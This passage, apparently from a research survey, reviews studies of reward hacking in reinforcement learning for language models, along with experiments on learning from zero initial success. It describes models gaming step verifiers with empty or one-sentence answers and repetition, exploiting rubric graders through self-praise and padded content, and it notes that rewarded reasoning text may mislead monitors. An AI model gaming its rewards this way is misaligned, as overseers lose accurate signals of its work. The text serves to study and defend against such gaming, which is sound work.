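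The runs in the last column stayed stable with correct answers for only about 800 of the 8,000 problems. The gain in accuracy is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it came almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for either reward alone. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the three rewards were within 0.7 points of each other. The stability suggests that unsolved problems may be safer to train on when mixed with solvable ones that have known answers, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test this on problems that a model always fails.

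### Giant steps, empty answers and endless repetition

Planning without solving was one of three ways the models exploited the verifier. Another was to write the whole solution as a single, very long step. This happened when the algorithm subtracted a baseline, the average step score of the other responses, once for every step. Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and two responses both have a total score of 0.6. A response with one step ends up with 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while one with six steps ends up with 0.6 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.6. Cheng and colleagues solved this by computing the baseline over tokens instead of steps.

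Some models stopped attempting the problem and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The verifier scores such an opening with no information about whether a solution will follow. The weakest-step rule delayed this exploit but couldn't prevent it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a verifier that writes out its judgement might fix this, but they didn't test one.

Known answers don't rule out exploitation either, because the answer checker can be wrong. In a run that combined both kinds of reward but doubled the step scores, many wrong responses were long and repetitive, which at first did no damage. At step 361, the checker began to mark some long, repetitive responses as correct. Training suddenly collapsed at step 365, with sharp drops in rewards and accuracy.

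Cheng and colleagues tried giving these responses no reward if a program found too much repeated text, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. The timing supports their explanation that false successes caused the collapse, but because this fix failed, they never confirmed it by preventing a collapse.

### Training on a verifier's score alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how easily step verifiers can be fooled. They studied two families, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. VPPO uses the Qwen verifier to find the first error.

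They began by editing solutions from ProcessBench, or the questions attached to them, and measuring how much the scores changed on average. These are results for the 7-billion-parameter verifiers:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
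| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both verifiers correctly ignored harmless changes of wording. But Skywork's scores hardly changed in response to unfounded assumptions, and Qwen's scores were almost the same when it wasn't given the question. The result for unrelated questions is uncertain, because the paper's text describes Skywork as penalising most of these mismatches and Qwen as missing them.

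Tiwari and colleagues then searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems. They tested the same tokens on eight wrong solutions from AIME 2025. The average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier rose from 0.31 to 0.92, while the larger Skywork verifier's rose only from 0.32 to 0.38 and Qwen's fell slightly. The search used the verifiers' internal gradients, which a model in training doesn't have access to, so it measures how bad the errors can get, not how soon they would emerge in training.

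Ordinary training still exposed serious errors in the verifiers. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only the verifier's score as the reward. With the small Skywork verifier, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen verifier, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

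The sentence contains no mistake, so a verifier that checks for mistakes gives it full marks. The gradient search had failed against this same verifier, so a verifier's resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence that it will resist another. Tiwari and colleagues also scored these responses by their weakest step, as PURE does, but this did not help because the responses had no faulty step to mark down.

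The model trained with Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% could come from better reasoning or from wrong content that the verifier scores highly.

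This is the closest evidence on what happens in groups where every attempt fails. Tiwari and colleagues don't compare these groups with others, but their model almost never solved a problem, and it earned no extra reward when it did. Methods that also reward correct answers face the same situation whenever a whole group fails.

Details of the method can still prevent particular exploits. VPPO gives a wrong response no reward if the verifier finds no error in it, so the empty sentence would earn nothing. A model might get around this by writing harmless text and then an obvious mistake, since VPPO rewards steps well before the first error.

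Rewarding the reasoning text can also make it less informative to people or programs that monitor the model, because the model learns to write what scores well.

### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

A response graded against a rubric can earn marks it doesn't deserve in two ways. The grader may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet every criterion but be poor in a way the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately.

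Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as a weak grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. They compared both graders with a panel of three leading models that were not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the stronger one agreed on 92% of both.

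Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which responses had newly gained credit and computed

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits have a total weight of 10 and the panel unanimously rejects credits worth 4, the rate is 40%.

| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
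|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Some credits appear or disappear by chance as the responses vary, so a rate above zero doesn't prove that the model is exploiting the grader. The rise under the weak grader is stronger evidence. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise on medical questions. On HealthBench, the score under the weak grader peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score under the strong grader kept improving until the end of training.

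The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. In the earlier question about warfarin and aspirin, a grader might give credit for paracetamol alone when the criterion requires both paracetamol and a safe dose. It might also give credit for a bleeding warning when the response only advises against aspirin, because the grader infers the reason. Or it might accept a general remark about drug interactions in place of the specific warning. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, and the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

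To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

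The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding faults or getting facts right. It's easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became much longer and contained more false claims. But these are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the explanation by training with rebalanced rubrics.

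The stronger grader also reduced this second problem but did not eliminate it. Overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical questions and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions. Both results come from one training run per setting and depend on the panel, whose members could share the graders' blind spots.

For developers who can't afford such a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those responses falls when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric scores peaked. The measure can therefore show when to stop training against a weak grader, but it can't reveal faults that the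 rubric doesn't cover.

### How exploitation begins

Real graders have many biases at once, so it's hard to tell which one a model has found and when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases instead. In their environment, CHERRL, one grader scores the response under the rubric, and a second looks only for a chosen feature. The reward is

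rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself and a rigid format. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with one feature at a time on health questions and instruction-following tasks. They counted exploitation as starting at the first training step where the bonus had clearly made the reward diverge from the rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

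They explain the timing by how often the feature accompanied good work in the first 60 steps. They measure this with the odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If the feature appears in 20% of successes and 10% of failures, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature appears more often in failures.

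| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset, training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the model exploited a feature earlier if it had appeared more often in good responses. Rewarding good work also reinforces features that are common in it, and discourages features that mostly accompany failures. The model never exploited the bias in the two remaining combinations, which were blessings in instruction-following tasks and the rigid format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the responses for the model to discover them during training.

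Six runs are little evidence for a general rule, but if the explanation is right, exploitation might begin earlier on unsolved problems. If every response is equally poor, there is no good response to outscore those that use a feature such as self-praise.

Once the model began exploiting a feature, the share of responses with that feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in 100 steps, except for the rigid format. The model could produce that format only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on how quickly the format spread.

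The damage varied with the bonus and the benchmark. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonuses for words and blessings, it rose only to 44.4 and 43.2, and with the self-praise bonus it fell to 36.1. Some models that exploited a bonus lost little on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by another language model, possibly because that judge also gave higher scores for the same features.

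Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation without being told which bias was planted. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut and then narrows down when it began. The best version's estimates differed from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Monitors that judged the reasoning one step at a time detected only three of the six cases. Each run had a single, strong bias, so real cases may be harder to detect.

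### Rewarding a different part of the rubric each time

One defence is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at every training step and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. It scores all responses in a group on the same criteria, because otherwise one response could score higher just because its criteria were easier. The method needs no extra grading.

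Suppose two responses each lead the rest of their group by 4 points. One leads because of a single criterion worth 4 points, the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If dropout removes each criterion with 50% probability, both leads average 2 points, but the first is either 0 or 4, while the second is between 1 and 3 points 88% of the time. Dropout therefore makes the reward vary most for a response that relies on one trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

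They trained models with GPT-4o mini as the grader and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score responses to separate test questions. The table shows the stronger model's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
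| Qwen3-1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped most on science questions. The medical gains are less certain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter run with half the criteria removed, the score was 23.1 instead of 26.2, so the gain disappeared. The 8-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria removed than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

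Similar criteria weaken dropout, because when one is removed, another can still reward the same shortcut. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and removing whole groups, which raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because it is measured against the weaker of the two medical runs with ordinary dropout. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and the grouped version 25.1.

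Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8, so stopping training at the peak would have preserved more of the score than dropout did. Finding the peak requires occasional checks with a better grader, and the stronger model cost about 20 times as much as the training grader.

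The method also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The stronger model scored the test responses against rubrics too, so the experiment mostly measures protection against grader errors. Another drawback of dropout is that if the responses in an all-failed group differ on only one criterion, removing half the criteria leaves them tied half the time.

### Checking criteria with code and hiding the answer

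Another defence is to give the grader less to judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), does this for questions about images. Suppose a criterion requires the response to give the time on a pictured clock as 10:15. A language model copies out the time stated in the response, and a program compares it with 10:15. The language model isn't given the correct time or the picture, because it might copy the correct time or read the clock itself instead of using the response. A grader still handles criteria that need judgement, such as whether an explanation matches a reference in meaning, but it isn't given the picture either.

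Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses, divided equally among four kinds. The table shows how often the grader wrongly gave credit, in percent, for the three kinds that fooled it most:

| Set-up | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Picture visible | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
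| Correct values visible | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No check by a program | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

All four set-ups were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses and differed only on the faulty ones, so a grader's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation. Even with every precaution, the grader gave undeserved credit to 18% of the responses designed to fool it. These responses were fixed in advance, whereas a model in training could keep searching for ones that still fool the grader.

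Training with the full method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on 15 visual benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Rewarding only the final answer raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the method with an ordinary rubric reward, so its gain of roughly one to two points over the answer-only reward could come from the rubrics rather than the precautions.

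The method also marks some criteria as essential. A response that fails any of them gets zero reward, so it can't make up for a serious failure by collecting minor points. But when every response in a group fails the same essential criterion, they all get zero and the group is tied again.

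## Whether dense rewards lead to full solutions from zero initial success

Most experiments with dense rewards start from a model that already solves some of its training problems, so they can't show whether partial credit leads to a first full solution. Three studies started with models at or near zero success and counted complete solutions. In one, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100%. In another, it stayed at zero until the researchers added easier problems. In the third, it rose above 90% for a model that started at 4% but stayed at zero for one that started at zero.

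### Puzzle programs the model had never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems grouped into families, each requiring one kind of solution. Several families adapt Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries. Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a small programming language for these factories, so no model could have trained on solutions written in it.

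A program consists mainly of pullers and painters. A puller removes the first colour from the tape, and that colour determines the next instruction. A painter adds a colour to the end of the tape. In the HAS family, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, had a pass@128 of 0 on this family. If that means 128 programs for each of the 100 test puzzles, all 12,800 failed, which puts the average success rate below about 0.023% with 95% confidence. Sun and colleagues then trained the model on 742 other HAS puzzles. Each training step used 48 puzzles and 16 programs per puzzle, or 768 programs in all. They compared three rewards:

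| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with a full-solve rate below 0.01% |
| Share of tests passed, then binary | Full-solve rate below 1% for about 450 more steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The model writes a working program about once every 13 steps at a full-solve rate of 0.01%, and nearly eight per step at 1%. The warm-up on partial credit therefore only had to raise the success rate from almost zero to a low level. The binary reward could then drive further learning, because a lone success in a group of 16 gets a large advantage. The model wrote about 346,000 programs in the 450 flat steps, so even a rate of 0.01% would have given it about 35 successes to learn from, too few to show in the average.

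A program that checks for only the first four colours of a five-colour sequence gets many tapes right, so adding the last check may raise the share of tests passed only slightly. Under the binary reward, adding it earns a full point. This may be why partial credit alone stopped short of full solutions, and it fits Shang and colleagues' finding that partial credit can keep a model producing mediocre answers.

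Sun and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the flat stretch. When they included up to three recent successful responses in a puzzle's group, the sudden rise came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly. Training became less stable when they also showed the model its failed tests and let it continue, though the rise still came earlier.

The same pattern of a long wait and a sudden rise appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family. A sudden rise doesn't prove that partial credit caused it, because one also occurred with the binary reward alone on programs that simulate bouncing balls, where the untrained model already solved some problems. All the runs used the same random seed, so we can't tell how much the length of the wait depends on luck.

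The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family. The share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, while the full-solve rate stayed at zero. The family's name suggests that a program has to put a colour at the front of the tape, which may explain the failure. Painters only add to the end, so the program would have to paint the new colour there and then move the old colours from the front to the back, one at a time, until the new colour comes first. A program that doesn't do this may pass a few tests, but fixing its small mistakes won't lead to this method.

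### Step rewards on a graph search

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) used a task with simpler rules. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches and must write out the ten-node path from the central node to a given end point. The reward is 1 only if the whole path is correct. A random choice of branch is right one time in ten, so a success rate near zero suggests that the model also couldn't reliably follow a branch to its end.

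They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with four methods. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. VinePPO scores steps by sampling continuations from the model itself, while progress rewards use continuations from a separate prover. Best-of-N fine-tuning encourages varied responses by aiming for at least one success among several attempts.

None of the four methods ever produced a correct path, even though the two with step rewards trained about five times as long as the others. All four learned the task on smaller graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with about 20% success, so faulty code probably doesn't explain the failures on the larger graphs.

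VinePPO gave the model no learning signal because none of the model's continuations succeeded. Progress rewards also gave no signal when the prover was the untrained model with four tries. Prakash and Buvanesh then built two stronger provers by training copies of the model on easier graphs, in one case together with the ten-branch graphs. These provers solved about 65% and 85% of the ten-branch graphs and gave non-zero credit to about 50% and 60% of steps early in training, but the model being trained still never solved the task. Its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space.

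Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model, so steps that helped a prover didn't help the model. The provers may also have been too strong. Each had four tries at finishing a path, and if a single try succeeds 65% of the time, at least one of four succeeds about 98.5% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because this estimate assumes that the tries are independent and all graphs are equally hard. At a rate near that, a helpful step could hardly raise the prover's chance of success, but a misleading one could lower it. Text with no information about the graph would then be safer than a real attempt, which might explain the repetition.

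The experiment tested only dense rewards that depended on some model completing the path, so it doesn't show that dense rewards in general fail when initial success is zero. The researchers knew the correct path for each graph and could have rewarded the share of nodes that a response got right, but they didn't test this.

### Adding easier graphs

What did work was mixing easier graphs into the training set in equal numbers, with the binary reward and no change to the algorithm. The choice of easier graphs mattered:

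| Easier graphs in the mixture | Result on ten branches of ten nodes |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | Learned |
| Two branches of five nodes | Not learned |
| Five branches of two nodes | Not learned |
| All three kinds | Learned |

When the easy problems had two branches, the model learned to explore only two before answering, even on graphs with ten. When they had paths of two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection and never go back to try another branch. In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. A researcher may not know in advance which easier problems will help, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including all available difficulty levels.

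The weaker of the two new provers trained only on easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, yet it solved about 65% of the ten-branch graphs. In the successful mixture, the hard graphs probably contributed nothing until the model had learned enough from easier ones to find some correct paths.

### Five milestones for one competition problem

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, the third study, Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, the one about counting integer solutions of 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. They wrote five milestones for it, and a 32-billion-parameter language model judged which of them each response had reached:

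| Milestone | Credit |
|---|---|
| Sets up a correct approach, such as factoring | 0.05 |
| Finds the correct relations between x and y | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the solutions correctly in at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the solution (0, 0), which both cases include | 0.25 |

The credit grows from one milestone to the next to discourage the model from stopping after a few easy steps. The correct answer, 117, earns 1 regardless of the reasoning, and the near miss 118 earns 0.6. The reward falls by 0.3 if a response repeats itself without reaching the answer and by 0.5 if it doesn't mark a final answer, but the reward can't go below zero.

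Clay and colleagues also prepared two altered models before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one on the correct answer and trained the other to avoid it. The table shows how often each model then solved the problem, as a percentage of 128 attempts:

| Starting model | Before training | Binary reward | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the answer | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
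| Trained to avoid the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows a very large benefit from partial credit, but the model started with a success rate of 3.9%. At that rate, a group of 16 rollouts would contain at least one correct answer 47% of the time. The experiment shows that good milestones can speed up learning when successes are uncommon, but it doesn't show that they can lead to a first success.

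Training and testing also used the same problem, so a model could have scored well by memorising the answer, 117. Clay and colleagues read some of the responses and found valid solutions that differed from the one they used for fine-tuning, which makes pure memorisation less likely. Testing the trained model on the same equation with other coefficients would have shown whether it learned the method.

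The model that avoided the answer is the more relevant case for zero success. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6, the most that any response can earn without answering 117, but its success rate stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues interpret the rise as the model relearning the intermediate steps. However, a response can earn 0.6 just by answering 118, with no correct reasoning, and they don't report which answers the model gave.

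Either way, nearly every response must have earned close to the maximum. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group, so it learns no more from a group where every response earns 0.6 than from one where every response earns zero. A single answer of 117 would have scored 0.4 points higher than the rest, but the model had learned to avoid that answer.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. Their results support this for initial success rates of a few percent or, in the film-quotation experiment, about half a percent. All their runs that started at zero, on either task, ended at zero.

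### Why the results differ

The next table compares the three studies. The third column shows whether the reward distinguished between failed attempts.

| Experiment | Success before training | Failures distinguished | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAS puzzles, tests and then binary | 0 | yes | nearly 100% |
| PREPEND puzzles, tests | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Graph search, model's own continuations | 0 | no | 0 |
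| Graph search, stronger provers | 0 | yes | 0 |
| AIME problem, unaltered model | 3.9% | yes | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, model trained to avoid the answer | 0 | yes, up to about 0.6 | 0 |

VinePPO failed because it had no earlier successes. But PREPEND, the stronger provers and the model that avoided the answer all had rewards that differed between failures and still ended at zero, so such rewards are not enough to produce full solutions.

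One likely difference is whether the work that earns credit can be extended into a full solution. A HAS program that checks for four of five colours needs one more check of the same kind. Sun and colleagues also found evidence for this explanation when they replaced partial credit with easier puzzles. They first trained the model on basic families and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, REGEX or COMPR. In REGEX, programs look for repeated patterns on the tape. In COMPR, programs read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold, such as 27.

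In both studies, an easier task helped only if it taught something the hard task needed. After training on REGEX, the model solved nearly all the HAS puzzles, but after COMPR its success rate on them stayed low. Finding a sequence, as HAS requires, is similar to finding a pattern but not to comparing numbers. In the graph experiments, practice with two branches taught a habit that was useless with ten.

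Related practice isn't enough if the model too rarely produces the last step. The model that avoided 117 may have had every other skill the problem required. The minimum success rate needed depends on the amount of training. Over the 346,000 programs in the flat stretch on HAS, a model with a success rate of one in 100,000 would succeed about three times. At one in a million, it would have a 71% chance of never succeeding. The warm-up had to raise the model's success rate above roughly that range.

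The number of related problems probably matters too. Nearly the same program structure solves all 742 HAS puzzles, so one success can make the others easier. If some sequences are shorter, they may also have served as easier practice. Clay and colleagues used only one problem, so the model that avoided the answer could not benefit from solving related ones.

These explanations fit the results, but no experiment has distinguished between them. The HAS warm-up may have helped partly by teaching the model to write valid programs in an unfamiliar language. Repeating the warm-up with a reward only for valid programs would show how much the test results added.

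### Ordinary programming problems and agent tasks

Li and colleagues ran the closest test of the DELTA method on ordinary programming problems, and found that switching from partial credit to the binary reward did no better than using the binary reward throughout. Their binary and partial-credit versions differed on 97 training problems, of which one version solved 52 and the other 45, so partial credit gave no clear advantage in reaching new problems. The comparison doesn't identify which problems the model had never solved before training.

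A shortage of distinct rewards doesn't explain this result, since 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained at least three different scores. Li and colleagues examined 20 groups without a full solution and found that some failed programs pushed the model towards a known correct program while others in the same group pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled.

The mixture of problems may also explain why DELTA's success didn't carry over. Li and colleagues' model trained on each problem about 14 times on average, compared with about 36 times per puzzle in the HAS run. Many of Li and colleagues' problems also needed different algorithms, while the HAS puzzles all needed the same idea. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that a large mixed set gives a model too little practice on any one hard problem, and that benchmark averages hide what happens on problems the base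 model never solved.

Partial credit can be nearly as rare as full credit on harder tasks. *What Broke & Why* describes a 14-billion-parameter agent that trained on about 280 bugs from SWE-bench. When the researchers stopped training after 146 steps, only about 5% of the agent's attempts passed any test. The average reward had fallen from 0.196 to 0.181, and the agent had gained no new ability to fix bugs. If no attempt can earn more than 1, attempts that passed at least one test contributed at most about 0.05 to that average. Most of the reward therefore came from attempts that passed no tests, and that part can't have measured progress on the tests.

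Yang and colleagues built many separate checks into their terminal agent's training tasks, which made partial credit more useful. But most of the agent's gain came on tasks of medium difficulty, so the result doesn't show what happens on tasks the agent had never completed.

### Mathematics problems with no sampled solution

In mathematics, researchers first have to check that a problem is beyond the model's ability and not just its length limit. *POPE* (2026) defines a hard problem as one where pass@k stays close to zero for a large k, and tests this with k up to 128. It allows Qwen3-4B-Instruct up to 32,000 tokens per response, because a shorter limit makes some solvable problems look unsolvable. The model can often learn to solve those problems during training by writing more briefly. On hard problems, progress with outcome rewards stalls even with longer training, while the model keeps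 improving on easy ones.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests step credit on difficult problems, but defines difficulty much more loosely. The training set contained the 1,758 of 5,584 MATH training problems that the starting model solved at most three times in eight attempts, including 823 it never solved. The researchers trained for 50 steps with each of three rewards: the answer key, a judge model that sees no reference answer, and the answer key plus step credit from the judge for failed attempts. The combination scored highest on the 134 hardest problems of MATH-500, at 52.1%. The judge alone did worse than the answer key, although it had matched the key when the training set included easier problems.

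The combination's lead is weak evidence about problems the model has never solved. The model had already solved 935 of the 1,758 problems at least once, and those could account for the gain.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* reports the most encouraging result in mathematics. Its method rewards each segment of a response for reaching new intermediate results of a reference solution, even if the response fails.

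The paper's analysis shows how much this could help on long problems. Suppose a solution has n intermediate results, and the model reaches each one with probability p once it has the earlier ones. The strength of the training signal relative to its noise is proportional to p^(n/2) with the binary reward, but to 1/√n when the reward is the share of results reached. With p = 0.5 and n = 20, these are about 0.001 and 0.22. The calculation assumes that every result is about equally reachable, so it doesn't show a similar benefit when one result needs an idea that the model almost never has.

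The researchers report that outcome rewards led to no progress on very hard mathematics problems, where the model's success rate was close to zero. Training with segment rewards raised both the success rate and pass@k when the model could write longer responses at test time. This is better evidence than a rise in partial scores, because the tests count only correct answers. But a success rate close to zero may still produce occasional successes, and the method needs a complete reference solution for every training problem.

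*ExpRL* (2026) also relies on reference solutions and, like DELTA, uses dense rewards only to prepare a model for training on final answers. A language model compares each response with the reference and scores either the whole response or its steps. The researchers check whether pass@1 and pass@k rise during this preparation, since a higher pass@k means the model will produce more successes in later training. They designed the method for problems where the model rarely samples a correct answer, including problems with some initial success.

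*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) applies a clearer standard by selecting mathematics problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts. Ordinary GRPO on these problems brought little or no improvement. The researchers then rewrote the problems in easier formats, which the model solved more often, and fine-tuned it on its successful responses. Its accuracy on the original versions also rose. As with the easier graphs, the model improved without partial credit once it had a version of the task that it could sometimes solve.
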